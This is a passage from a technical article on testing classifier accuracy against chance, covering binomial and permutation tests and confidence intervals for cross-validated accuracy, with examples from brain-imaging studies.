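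Schreiber and Krekelberg then tested each block ten times, each time paired with a different block from the other condition. The mean accuracy over the null datasets stayed at 50%, but when they treated all 150 tests as independent coin flips, 16% of the datasets were significant. Raising n to 150 lowered the threshold from 80% to 57% (86 correct), which was not justified because the extra tests reused the same 30 blocks.

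The two results together give a rough idea of how much information the data held. If the null accuracies were approximately normal and 16% of them exceeded 57%, their standard deviation was about 7 points, the same as for the proportion of heads in about 46 independent coin flips. Those 46 flips outnumber the 15 folds but are far fewer than the 150 tests or the 240 time points. A binomial test that treated all the time points as independent would have put the threshold at about 56%, which more than a fifth of null datasets would have reached.

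The same calculation applies to Noirhomme and colleagues' repeated ten-fold cross-validation. Counting each of the 100 examples once gave a false positive rate of 7%, which implies that average accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6 points across null datasets. If an analyst counted all 1,000 predictions, the threshold would fall to 52.7%, and about a third of null datasets would pass it. With more repetitions, the threshold approaches 50%, while each dataset's average accuracy settles at its own value. About half of null datasets settle above 50%, so the false positive rate approaches one half.

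In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two classifiers, where a difference in either direction counts, and found that the false-positive rate can approach 100%. They stress that the error is in treating the repetitions as new data, not in repeating cross-validation, which gives a steadier estimate.

### Why a t-test over the folds does not help

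Because a fold's score is an average, an analyst may turn to a t-test, which uses the observed spread of the scores instead of assuming the spread expected from coin flips. Schreiber and Krekelberg tested whether the mean over folds differed from 50%. The false positive rate was above 5% even for a single run of cross-validation, and it rose as they added repetitions. Like any estimate based on the spread between folds, the t-test does not account for the covariance between them.

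Error bars on a graph of cross-validated accuracy often have the same defect. If they show the standard error over folds, a reader who checks whether the bar reaches down to 50% is in effect doing this t-test by eye. Schreiber and Krekelberg suggest marking the 95th percentile of the null distribution on the graph instead, so that readers can see the accuracy that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

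A t-test is better justified when each accuracy comes from a different person. Suppose a study records 100 trials from each of 20 volunteers and cross-validates each person's data separately. The 20 accuracies come from separate data, so they are independent even though the predictions behind each accuracy are not. Hebart considers t-tests at this level mostly valid but rather conservative, provided that the individual accuracies have no upward bias. The extra variance from cross-validation increases the spread of accuracies across volunteers, which the t-test can take into account.

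### The case for the binomial threshold

Researchers had reasons to use the binomial test for cross-validation. For years, the usual advice in brain imaging was to treat the pooled result as if it came from a single classifier tested on independent data. Kohavi's stability argument supports this advice, and Combrisson and Jerbi also cite a 1996 study by Martin and Hirschberg that supported the binomial assumption for ten-fold cross-validation with small samples.

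Combrisson and Jerbi were worried about studies that used no test at all. They name 15 brain-decoding studies that compared classifiers or experimental conditions but did not test accuracy against chance in a way that allowed for sample size. If a classifier guesses by coin flip, its accuracy on 100 predictions will be above 50% in 46% of cases. Treating every accuracy above 50% as evidence of a signal therefore produces far more false positives than using a binomial threshold with a real false positive rate of 8%, or even 13%.

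Combrisson and Jerbi also compared the binomial thresholds with thresholds from 10,000 permutations of random noise, classified with linear discriminant analysis. The two sets were close at the 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% levels, though the permutation thresholds were slightly higher in small samples. This gap soon vanished as the sample grew. They then classified recordings from four volunteers and four epilepsy patients, taken just before a stimulus appeared, when the brain could not yet contain information about it. The highest accuracies again followed the binomial threshold reasonably well as the number of trials increased.

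These results show that the binomial threshold can be a good approximation, but they don't show that it usually is. Combrisson and Jerbi acknowledge that cross-validation violates the independence assumption and tends to make p-values too small. They cite Noirhomme and colleagues' simulations and accept that the deviations can matter below about 100 examples. They suggest running both tests on part of the data and using the faster binomial formula only if the two agree.

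Papers such as *Where do I go?* have since used the figure of 100 examples to justify skipping the permutation test. But Noirhomme and colleagues found false positive rates between 0% and 13% with exactly 100 examples, depending on the cross-validation scheme, the classifier and the number of features. The extra variance also may not shrink relative to the binomial variance as the sample grows, so no particular sample size makes the test safe.

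A more recent argument for the binomial test comes from *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026). When the researchers shuffled the labels within each participant, the average accuracy over 40 two-class analyses was 49.1%, not 50%. They concluded that p-values from the shuffled data would be too small, and used the binomial threshold to decide whether a participant was above chance. But a null average slightly below 50% does not by itself invalidate a permutation test, because the same downward shift affects the real result if the real labels are also unrelated to the data. The p-values are wrong only if shuffling changes something else, such as the similarity between neighbouring recordings with the same label. The binomial test also ignores that similarity, so switching to it does not remove the problem.

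### What the simulations on small samples showed

Vabalas and colleagues dispute Combrisson and Jerbi's explanation of why random noise can give accuracies of 70%. Combrisson and Jerbi argue that small samples approximate true randomness poorly and that the 50% chance level strictly holds only for an infinite sample. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) repeat this point in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a tutorial on psychiatric brain imaging. Vabalas and colleagues reply that if small samples were the cause, nested cross-validation and a single training/test split should also have given results above 50%. In their simulations, neither method averaged above 50% at any sample size. They conclude that high accuracies on noise come from using test data to develop the classifier.

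Vabalas and colleagues correctly describe the average accuracy, while Combrisson and Jerbi correctly describe how much accuracy varies between individual datasets. Combrisson and Jerbi used ordinary stratified cross-validation with no feature selection, so their procedure lacked the main leak in Vabalas and colleagues' "K-fold" analysis. An occasional accuracy of 70% on 24 examples can occur without leakage, since guessing by coin flip gets at least 17 of 24 right 3.2% of the time.

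Combrisson and Jerbi's wording does invite the misunderstanding. The expected accuracy of random guessing is 50% for a sample of any size, and only the scatter around it shrinks as the sample grows. Hebart makes the same distinction for cross-validation, where the mean under the null is correct but the variance is not binomial. (Leave-one-out with balanced classes is an exception, because its mean can fall below 50%.)

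The distinction matters because a significance test accounts only for scatter. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues selected features on a whole dataset of random noise, with 160 examples and 20,000 features, and obtained an accuracy of 91%. That accuracy would be overwhelmingly significant in a binomial test, which can rule out luck as an explanation but not leakage from the feature selection.

### When the binomial test is exact, tolerable or invalid

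The binomial test is exact when a finished classifier is tested on a separate set of independent examples. Noirhomme and colleagues call the test perfectly valid in this case, and their two-dataset simulation confirms it. A permutation test would take longer and offer no advantage.

For cross-validated predictions, the binomial test is tolerable as a rough check if the analyst counts each independent person once and the result is far from the threshold. In the worst of Noirhomme and colleagues' settings with 100 examples, holding the false positive rate at 5% would have required an accuracy of about 63%, rather than the binomial threshold of 59%. A leak-free accuracy of 80% would be convincing by either standard, but 60% would pass only the binomial one. Requiring a binomial p-value below 0.01 gives some protection. It kept the false positive rate at or below 3% in all their settings except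 the support vector machine with 40 features, where the rate was 7%.

A result below the binomial threshold is harder to interpret, because with repeated two-fold cross-validation or very many features, the test can be conservative enough to miss a real effect, as it apparently did in the Parkinson's data. Analysts should not report such a result as evidence that the data contain no signal.

The binomial test is invalid if the analyst counts folds, repetitions or related measurements from one person as independent trials. It is also the wrong tool for results close to the threshold, including those of all three brain-injured patients it identified. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, which describes software for analysing brain images, advises against using binomial tests on cross-validated accuracies at all. That is a sensible default, since Noirhomme and colleagues' permutation tests took only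 a few seconds on each of their clinical datasets. But an invalid test does not make a finding false, as Zeng and colleagues point out when discussing classifier comparisons. A published accuracy with a binomial p-value may still remain significant when the analysis is repeated with shuffled labels.

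## Running a permutation test that matches the study design

A permutation test replaces the binomial distribution with the distribution of accuracies from repeating the analysis on shuffled labels. The p-value is valid if each repetition runs the full analysis and the shuffling matches how the data were collected.

### The procedure

Suppose a team has one scan from each of 20 patients and 20 healthy people.

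1. Fix the whole analysis in advance, including the classifier, the settings to try, the number of folds and repetitions, and the score.
2. Run it with the real labels and record the accuracy.
3. Shuffle the 40 labels among the 40 people and leave the measurements as they are.
4. Repeat every step that depends on the data, from stratifying the folds and selecting features to tuning, training and testing, in all folds and all repetitions. Record the resulting accuracy.
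5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles until there are m shuffled accuracies.
6. Count the shuffles, b, whose accuracy is at least as high as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If 23 of 999 shuffles reach the real accuracy, p = 24/1,000 = 0.024. Another 999 shuffles would give a slightly different answer, with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024 \times 0.976}{999}} \approx 0.005$$

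That is precise enough to place the result below 0.05. A p-value of 0.045 would require more shuffles, and 9,999 would reduce the standard error to about 0.002.

The 1 in the formula stands for the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m is not a valid p-value. If the labels are unrelated to the measurements and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 shuffles, b/m is 0.05 or less when b is 0 or 1, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 999 shuffles, the error is negligible for a single test but not for thousands of tests. If an analyst tests 30,000 unrelated genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have b = 0. Using b/m would give those genes p-values of exactly zero, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

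### Repeating the whole analysis

If the labels are unrelated to the measurements, the real analysis is one more draw from the same process as the shuffled ones, so its accuracy is equally likely to take any rank among them. This holds even when the folds are dependent, because the shuffled analyses have the same dependence. It widens the distribution of shuffled accuracies as much as the distribution of real accuracies on null data, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. This is why Noirhomme and colleagues' permutation tests kept the false positive rate close to 5%, while the binomial test did not.

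The same reasoning applies to bias. If an analyst selects features on the whole dataset and repeats that selection after every shuffle, the shuffled accuracies will also be too high, so the p-value will still be valid, although the accuracy itself will remain a biased estimate.

Many analyses shuffle less than this. Etzel and Braver (2013), in *MVPA Permutation Schemes*, compared several schemes on simulated brain-imaging data. In one dataset with an accuracy of 64%, relabelling the whole dataset once per shuffle and keeping those labels in every fold gave p = 0.013. Drawing new labels in each fold gave p = 0.001, or p = 0.005 when they relabelled only the training data. In another dataset, the p-values in the same order were 0.061, 0.032 and 0.028, so whether the result was significant at the 0.05 level depended on the scheme.

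Reshuffling the labels in every fold makes the classifiers within one shuffle less alike than the real ones. Their results no longer rise and fall together, so accuracy varies too little from one shuffle to the next. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) reports simulations in which the only valid strategy was to run the entire cross-validation on each relabelled dataset.

The other versions are still in use. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten sizes of feature set, and correctly repeated the feature selection and kept the best of the ten accuracies in each of its 10,000 shuffles. But it drew new training labels in every fold and left the test labels unchanged. *MVPANI*, a software toolkit for brain-imaging analysis, also shuffles only the training labels. Etzel and Braver think relabelling only one side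 may be preferable when the training and test data are separate datasets, such as recordings from different days. In ordinary cross-validation, a reader needs to know which labels the analyst shuffled and when.

Stratified folds can cause a less obvious mismatch. Suppose an analyst makes five exactly stratified folds for ten patients and ten healthy people, then shuffles all 20 labels but keeps the old folds. The real analysis has two people from each class in every fold, but most shuffled analyses do not. A majority-vote classifier scores 50% with the real labels. With shuffled labels it can reach 50% only if every fold happens to hold two of each class again, and the share of labellings that do so is

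$$\binom{4}{2}^5 \Big/ \binom{20}{10} = \frac{7{,}776}{184{,}756} \approx 0.042$$

A classifier that has learned nothing would therefore have a p-value of 0.042 in every such study. To prevent this, the analyst can form new stratified folds after each shuffle, or shuffle labels only within folds.

### Shuffling only what could have been swapped

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping labels would not change the distribution of the data. This is reasonable for 40 unrelated people with one scan each, because if the disease has no effect on the scans, any 20 scans could equally well have come from the patients.

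The assumption fails when neighbouring measurements resemble each other and share a label, as in the simulated brain scans of Schreiber and Krekelberg. They first shuffled the labels of individual time points and found too many false positives on null data. With the original labels, the classifier tends to get neighbouring points right or wrong together. Shuffling individual labels breaks up these runs, so the shuffled accuracies vary too little. When they shuffled the labels of whole blocks instead, the false positive rate was the intended 5%. Holding out whole blocks in the cross-validation was not enough, because the labels also had to be shuffled by block.

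Blocks can also be related to each other. Schreiber and Krekelberg mention breathing, head movement and scanner drift, which can make measurements similar over longer periods. Shuffling within each scanner run prevents differences between runs from affecting the comparison. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns*, a study that decoded remembered sounds, shuffled within each of its four runs and used each run as one cross-validation fold.

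When the data come from several people, the right shuffle depends on whether the labels vary between people or within each person. If each person is either a patient or healthy, all of a person's scans must receive the same shuffled label because they are related examples, a problem Jamalabadi and colleagues examined. If each person experienced both conditions, the analyst should shuffle labels within each person, which keeps the number of examples per condition the same for everyone. Swapping labels between people would mix individual differences into the comparison.

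*Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI* describes a common way to combine results from separate analyses of each person. The researchers ran 100 shuffled analyses for each participant, keeping the original folds. They then picked one shuffled accuracy at random from each participant, averaged these over the group, and repeated this 100,000 times. They calculated the p-value by comparing the real group average with these shuffled averages. The null hypothesis is that nobody's data contain the information, so a significant result could come from a minority of participants.

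Analysts sometimes also restrict the shuffles to remove any trace of a real difference. These "balanced" shuffles put exactly half of each real class under each shuffled label. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, repeat an earlier warning that this produces too many false positives. For the test to be valid, the set of labellings must be the same whichever of its members is the real one, and balanced shuffles do not meet this condition. Keeping the class sizes constant, or shuffling freely within runs or people, meets it.

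### The smallest possible p-value

Eight people can be divided into two classes of four in

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

ways. One of these is the real labelling, so p cannot be below 1/70, or 0.014. The limit is often twice as high. If an algorithm treats both classes alike, calling every patient healthy and every healthy person a patient will leave the accuracy unchanged. The reversed labelling then always ties with the real one, and the smallest possible p is 2/70, or 0.029.

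| People in each class | Possible labellings | Smallest p | Smallest p if swapping class names changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With three people in each class, even perfect accuracy usually can't be significant at the 5% level. This limit depends on the number of units that the analyst shuffles. Schreiber and Krekelberg's shortest experiment kept 80 time points, but it had only five blocks of each condition and so only 252 possible labellings.

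Drawing 9,999 random shuffles of eight labels does not avoid the limit, because about one in 70 reproduces the real labelling. With so few possibilities, it is better to run each one once, and the formula still applies with m = 69. If the analyst instead draws at random from a small set and allows repeats, the formula gives a slightly high p-value. For five people per class, 100 shuffles and b = 0, it gives 0.0099, whereas Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact value of 0.0080 for a test without the doubling.

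Ties also raise the p-value. The accuracy of a single run on eight people can take only nine values, so several labellings may give the same accuracy as the real one. Hemerik and Goeman note that discrete data usually make permutation tests conservative for this reason. Averaging accuracy over repeated cross-validation allows more possible values, which makes ties less common.

### Computing time and early stopping

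Repeating the whole analysis can be slow. The nested cross-validation of 20 settings described earlier takes 405 rounds of training, so running it on 999 shuffles and the real labels takes 405,000. At a tenth of a second per round, that is about 11 hours on one processor, though the shuffles can run in parallel because none depends on another. *Permutation Tests for Classification* (Golland and Fischl, 2003), an early study, used 10,000 shuffles and trained 1,000 classifiers for each, or ten million for every combination of training and test size.

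An analyst can save time by using fewer shuffles. According to Phipson and Smyth, the only harm is a loss of statistical power, as long as the p-value is calculated correctly. But cutting steps out of each shuffled analysis is unsafe, because the shuffled results would no longer be comparable with the real one.

A stopping rule can save more computation. The analyst decides in advance to stop once, say, ten shuffles have matched or exceeded the real accuracy. If the tenth comes at shuffle L, the p-value is 10/L. If there are fewer than ten after 999 shuffles, the usual formula applies. A classifier near chance might need only 25 shuffles, giving p = 0.40, while a promising one would run for all 999. Stopping when the p-value first drops to 0.05 is invalid, because a null result already has a 5% chance of reaching that level after 19 shuffles, and every later check gives it another chance.

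### What a significant result means

Golland and Fischl describe the null hypothesis in two ways. The general version is that the two classes have the same distribution of measurements. The version for classifiers is that the chosen type of classifier cannot learn to predict the labels from the data. The second can be true when the first is false. For example, if two groups have the same average on every measurement but one group varies more, their distributions differ, yet a classifier with a straight boundary may be unable to use that difference.

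A longer version of the work, by Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, makes clear which statement the shuffles represent. Shuffling keeps the measurements and the class proportions but makes the two independent:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y)$$

A small p-value is therefore evidence that labels and measurements are related in some way, but it doesn't show why. If most patients were scanned on one machine and most healthy people on another, the difference between machines could produce the relation. A large p-value may mean that there is no relation, that the sample is too small, or that this classifier cannot find the relation.

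Golland and Fischl call significance a weaker guarantee than a bound on the classifier's true error, because it does not show how well the estimated accuracy will hold up on new people. Their study of cortical thickness in 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 50 healthy people illustrates the difference. With 40 people in the training set, accuracy was 70% or 71% whether they tested each classifier on 10, 20 or 40 others. The p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007. (The test was probably somewhat cautious. The real accuracy averaged over random draws from all 100 people, but each shuffled analysis used only one draw.)

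Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, treat the usual label shuffle as a test of whether the classifier has found real class structure. They add a test of whether the classifier uses relations between features. In this test, the analyst keeps the labels and shuffles each feature's values separately among members of the same class. This preserves each feature's relation to the label but breaks the relations between features within a class.

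Suppose two genes have the same average activity in patients and healthy people, but rise and fall together only in patients. A classifier that detects this pattern will do well on the real data and fall to chance after the within-class shuffle. If another classifier is just as accurate after the shuffle, it probably relies on the features one at a time. It may still predict very well, so a large p-value in this test does not mean the data contain no signal.

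### Whether accuracy is the right statistic

A valid test can still miss real effects. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) object mainly to using accuracy to find out whether two groups differ. A researcher with that aim could shuffle the labels in the same way but, instead of accuracy, use a direct measure of the difference between the groups, such as the distance between their average measurements. The choice depends on which statistic detects a real difference more often.

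Their basic simulation had 40 examples and 23 features, and the two classes differed by the same shift in every feature. They generated 1,000 datasets at each signal strength and tested each dataset with 300 shuffles. The accuracy statistics came from linear discriminant analysis and support vector machines, some with four-fold cross-validation and some scored on the training data. The direct tests detected the difference more often than the accuracy statistics did, most clearly when the signal was of intermediate strength. The pattern was similar with 400 examples and 230 features. When the data contained more extreme values, the direct tests' advantage was smaller but remained.

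Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest several reasons. Cross-validation learns the difference from only part of the data and measures it on another part. Accuracy also discards information, since a barely correct prediction counts as much as a clearly correct one. To isolate this loss, they compared linear discriminant analysis, scored on its own training data, with Hotelling's T², a version of the t-test for many measurements at once. Hotelling's test had roughly twice the power for intermediate signals. Finally, the best settings for prediction may not be the best for detection. A support vector machine with a strong fixed penalty detected the signal more often than one with a penalty tuned by inner cross-validation.

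They also reanalysed scans from about 200 people who had listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. With the same shuffles and correction for multiple testing, a direct test found 1,232 brain regions that distinguished the two kinds of sound, and a test of a support vector machine's accuracy found 441. The two lists shared 399 regions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, but its result is consistent with them.

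The advantage of direct tests depends on choosing a suitable one. When the groups differed along a direction in which the measurements varied little, neither direct tests nor accuracy was clearly better, and tests without a penalty did best. When only one feature carried a signal, tests designed for sparse differences did best. Some earlier studies had favoured accuracy, including one that used a neural network. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that the examples in that study had few features, which leaves enough data to learn to separate the classes well. An analyst who tries several direct tests and reports the smallest p-value has also tuned the analysis, and needs to repeat that choice in every shuffle.

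The objection is convincing when the goal is only to test whether two groups differ. But a clinic that wants to diagnose patients, or a team building a brain-computer interface, needs to know whether a particular classifier can predict labels. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept that accuracy may be the better statistic in such cases. A group difference can be highly significant in a large sample and still be too small to be useful for diagnosis.

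They recommend larger test sets, suitable penalties and the leave-one-out bootstrap to gain power while still using accuracy as the test statistic. For the bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws people with replacement to form training sets, then scores each person only with classifiers trained on draws that left that person out. Averaging over many draws makes the accuracy less coarse. In their simulations, the bootstrap had more power than four-fold cross-validation but less than the direct tests.

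Evidence on the number of folds is mixed. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* found that repeated split-half cross-validation, which trains on half the data each time, had the most power, although its accuracy was slightly lower. Mukherjee and colleagues, testing on everyone not used for training, got the lowest p-value in the cortical-thickness data when they trained on 50 of the 100 people. Larger training sets left too few people to test. By contrast, Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, simulated 40 examples with 200 features and missed fewer effects as the number of folds rose. False positives rose too, so part of that gain may not be real. They also found that the binomial test missed fewer effects than the permutation test but produced more false positives.

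### What the p-value leaves open

The shuffled accuracies show how results vary when there is no signal, so they do not give an interval for the accuracy of a classifier that has found a signal. A real signal can change both the variance of each prediction and the correlations between predictions. If the accuracy with the real labels is 70% and the middle 95% of shuffled accuracies run from 36% to 64%, moving that range up by 20 points would not produce a valid 95% interval.

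Separate permutation p-values for two classifiers don't show whether one is more accurate than the other. One classifier may have p = 0.03 and the other p = 0.08 when their accuracies differ by a single prediction. Shuffling the labels simulates both classifiers performing at chance, but the null hypothesis for a comparison is that they are equally accurate, which could mean both are 75% accurate.

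Comparing accuracy between two sets of measurements is also difficult, because accuracy can differ even when neural activity does not. Schreiber and Krekelberg simulated brain areas with the same neural signal but different blood-flow responses. Making the response last 50% longer raised accuracy by nearly 10%. The threshold for significance rose as well, so the permutation test within each area remained sound.

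## Giving a confidence interval for the accuracy

A team reporting a classifier's accuracy needs a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in a stated share of studies. If a thousand teams each calculate a 90% interval, about 900 of the intervals should contain the true accuracy.

### The usual interval and how often it misses

The usual method treats the n cross-validated predictions as independent:

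$$\hat{A} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})}{n-1}}$$

Here z is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 70 correct predictions out of 100, the 90% interval runs from 62.4% to 77.6%. Like the binomial test, the formula ignores the covariance between predictions, so the interval is usually too narrow.

In Bates and colleagues' simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, 90% intervals missed the true error in 31% of 1,000 simulated datasets instead of 10%. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, which explains the size of the failure. The true standard deviation was about 1.63 times the estimated one, so an interval meant to extend 1.645 standard deviations to each side extended only 1.01. A normally distributed estimate falls outside that range 31% of the time. The true accuracy was about 59%, so a typical interval extended 8.6 points to each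 side when it should have extended about 14.

The usual interval can also fail when there are more examples than features. With 100 examples, 20 features and ordinary logistic regression, it missed 18% of the time when the signal was weak and 14% when the signal was stronger. In linear regression with 20 features, it performed well only with about 400 examples or more.

### Which accuracy the interval should contain

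An interval can aim at the accuracy of the classifier at hand, A(D), or at the average accuracy of the procedure that produced it, $A_n$. For ordinary least-squares regression, Bates and colleagues proved that cross-validation tells an analyst nothing about how the model at hand differs from other models fitted to the same features with new outcomes. A further theorem shows how much this matters. Let $E_D$ be the true error of the model trained on dataset D, and X the features in that dataset. The variance of $E_D$ has two parts:

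$$\mathrm{Var}(E_D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(E_D \mid X)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[E_D \mid X]\right)$$

The variation in accuracy between models has two parts, one from the outcomes and one from the features. If the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, the part from the outcomes shrinks like 1/n and the part from the features like 1/n². Almost all the variation therefore comes from the outcomes, and cross-validation cannot detect this part. An interval for the accuracy of the model at hand has to allow for this variation as well as for the error in estimating the average accuracy, so it must be wider than an interval for the average. If the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows, the differences between models become negligible and the same interval works for both.

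There is no such theorem for classifiers. In Bates and colleagues' simulations of logistic regression, the cross-validated error correlated weakly with the classifier's own error and was slightly closer to the average error. In their simulated classification problems, the choice of target changed the usual interval's miss rate by at most two percentage points, much less than the error from ignoring the covariance.

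### Checking cross-validation against a withheld fold

Bates and colleagues propose an interval based on a direct measurement of how far cross-validation tends to be from the truth. (They call the method nested cross-validation, but it does not tune anything.) The true error E of a classifier is unknown, but its average error $\bar{e}$ on a withheld fold is a noisy, unbiased measurement of it. If $\hat{E}$ is a cross-validated estimate that did not use the withheld fold, then

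$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{E} - E)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{E} - \bar{e})^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{e} - E)^2\right]$$

The left side is the mean squared error that the interval needs. The analyst can estimate both terms on the right. For 100 people and ten folds, the method works as follows:

1. Withhold one fold of ten people.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 90 to get $\hat{E}$.
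3. Train a classifier on all 90 and test it on the withheld ten to get $\bar{e}$.
4. Record the squared difference $(\hat{E} - \bar{e})^2$. Also record the variance of the ten individual errors divided by ten, which estimates the noise in $\bar{e}$.
5. Repeat for every fold, and then for many new random divisions of the 100 people. Bates and colleagues use 200 divisions.
6. Subtract the average noise from the average squared difference. Multiply the result by 9/10, because the full dataset has 100 people and not 90, and take the square root.

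Suppose that the average squared difference is 0.0255 and the average noise is 0.0210. Their difference is 0.0045, which gives a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. For an accuracy of 70%, the usual formula gives 4.6 points. The 90% interval then extends 10.5 points to each side instead of 7.6.

The example also shows why the method needs so many repetitions. The method estimates a small quantity as the difference between two much larger ones, so a small error in either matters. To rule out implausible results, Bates and colleagues keep the standard error between the value for n independent predictions and the value for n/K. They centre the interval on the average of all the $\hat{E}$ values, after a correction for the smaller training sets.

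Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility theorem does not apply here, because it concerns a single run of cross-validation, while this method trains extra classifiers on smaller sets. Before the rescaling in step 6, the estimate is unbiased for nine-fold cross-validation on 90 people. The method still assumes that the estimate is roughly normal and that the examples are independent, so the formula for the noise will be wrong if there are several scans per person.

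The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the error of the classifier at hand. The target is 10%.

| Data | Usual interval | Bates and colleagues | Width relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 20 features, weak signal | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 examples, 20 features, stronger signal | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 examples, 1,000 unrelated features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
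| 200 examples, 1,000 unrelated features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Real crop data, 50 examples | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Real crop data, 100 examples | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The method removed most of the excess misses, but its intervals were somewhat too wide on easier problems and still missed too often on the hardest ones. In a regression problem with 50 real examples, the intervals missed 14% of the time even though they were 2.8 times as wide as usual.

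### The cost, and a shortcut for penalised regression

Each random division requires training one classifier for every pair of omitted folds and one for every single omitted fold, or K(K + 1)/2 in total. With 200 divisions, that comes to 3,000 rounds of training for five folds and 11,000 for ten. This is practical for a fast classifier, and Bates and colleagues ran the logistic regression with 90 examples in about ten seconds. But if every round also has to choose among 20 settings with four inner folds, each round becomes 81, and the five-fold total rises to 243,000.

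Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, show how to get the same interval from a single fit for some kinds of regression. In these models, the predictions for the training data are a fixed matrix H times the outcomes, $\hat{y} = Hy$. The residuals that a group of examples G would have if the analyst left it out of training then follow from the full fit:

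$$y_G - \hat{y}_G^{(-G)} = (I - H_{GG})^{-1}(y_G - \hat{y}_G)$$

For a single example, this means dividing its ordinary residual by $1 - H_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ measures the example's influence on its own prediction. Applying the formula to every fold and every pair of folds replaces the thousands of refits with operations on small matrices.

Cao and Stringer derive their interval for squared error, so it does not apply directly to accuracy. The identity could still help with a classifier that thresholds a ridge regression fitted to 0/1 labels, because it gives the score each person would have received if left out. The analyst could turn those scores into labels and use the resulting errors in the original method. This works only if the penalty and the features are the same in every fold.

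### Large-sample intervals

In a large enough sample, the usual interval can be correct. Bates and colleagues discuss two papers from 2020, Bayle and colleagues' *Cross-validation confidence intervals for test error* and Austern and Zhou's *Asymptotics of cross-validation*. Both prove that the cross-validated estimate approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and both give a standard error that is correct in the limit. The proofs require a stable algorithm, meaning one whose performance on new cases hardly changes when one training example is replaced.

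The intervals have different targets. Bayle and colleagues estimate the average accuracy of the K classifiers trained during cross-validation, none of which the team will use. This average changes with the dataset, so an interval can be valid for it and still be too narrow for $A_n$. Austern and Zhou estimate the average accuracy over all possible training sets, which is usually more useful. However, their standard error requires many runs of leave-one-out on datasets half the size, which Bates and colleagues consider infeasible for most algorithms.

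Stability is hard to guarantee in a small study. A majority-vote classifier trained on nearly equal classes can change its prediction for everyone when one person is replaced. The regression in the 90-example simulation picks a few of 1,000 features, and it could pick others if the group of people were slightly different. Bates and colleagues say it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to the failures they observed in small samples. They expect the usual interval to work better with more examples per feature and a stronger penalty. Their linear regression needed about 20 examples per feature, but this is not a general rule.

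### A separate test set

If a team can set aside test data, it can calculate an exact interval without assuming anything about the algorithm. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the accuracy at which there would be a 2.5% probability of getting at least the observed number of correct predictions. The upper limit is the accuracy at which there would be a 2.5% probability of getting that number or fewer. The table shows the limits for an observed accuracy of 70%.

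| Test cases | Correct | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 51% to 85% | 35 points |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | 6 points |

With 30 test cases, an accuracy of 70% is compatible with a classifier that is barely better than chance and with one that is right 85% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many test cases.

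In *Cross-validation failure*, Gaël Varoquaux illustrates the scatter with a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers had data from 144 people and scored each entry on two separate test sets of 30 and 28 people. The two scores for the same method commonly differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. Varoquaux halves this figure to get the error of one score, but if the two errors are independent and of similar size, it should be divided by √2, which gives about 11 points.

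The binomial interval applies to the classifier that the team tested. Many teams then retrain on all their data, which makes the interval only approximate for the final classifier. Bates and colleagues tested this practice, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. The intervals were about 2.2 times as wide as the usual cross-validated ones, as expected with a fifth as many test examples (√5 ≈ 2.24), but in the simulated classification problems they still missed the retrained classifier's error 13% to 20% of the time. Bates and colleagues report relatively accurate coverage in these problems for the classifier actually tested.

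On the crop data with 50 examples, the interval missed the true error 35% of the time, probably because it was computed with an approximate formula. With ten test examples and a true error of about 11%, a classifier makes no mistakes roughly 32% of the time. When that happens, the standard arcsine approximation gives a 90% interval for the error with an upper limit of 6.6%, which is below the true error. The exact method gives an upper limit of 26%. The exact interval is therefore the better choice when there are few test cases.

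A separate test set is the best choice when data are plentiful or when a second hospital can provide new patients, but a small study rarely has enough patients to set some aside.

### Testing each person before training on them

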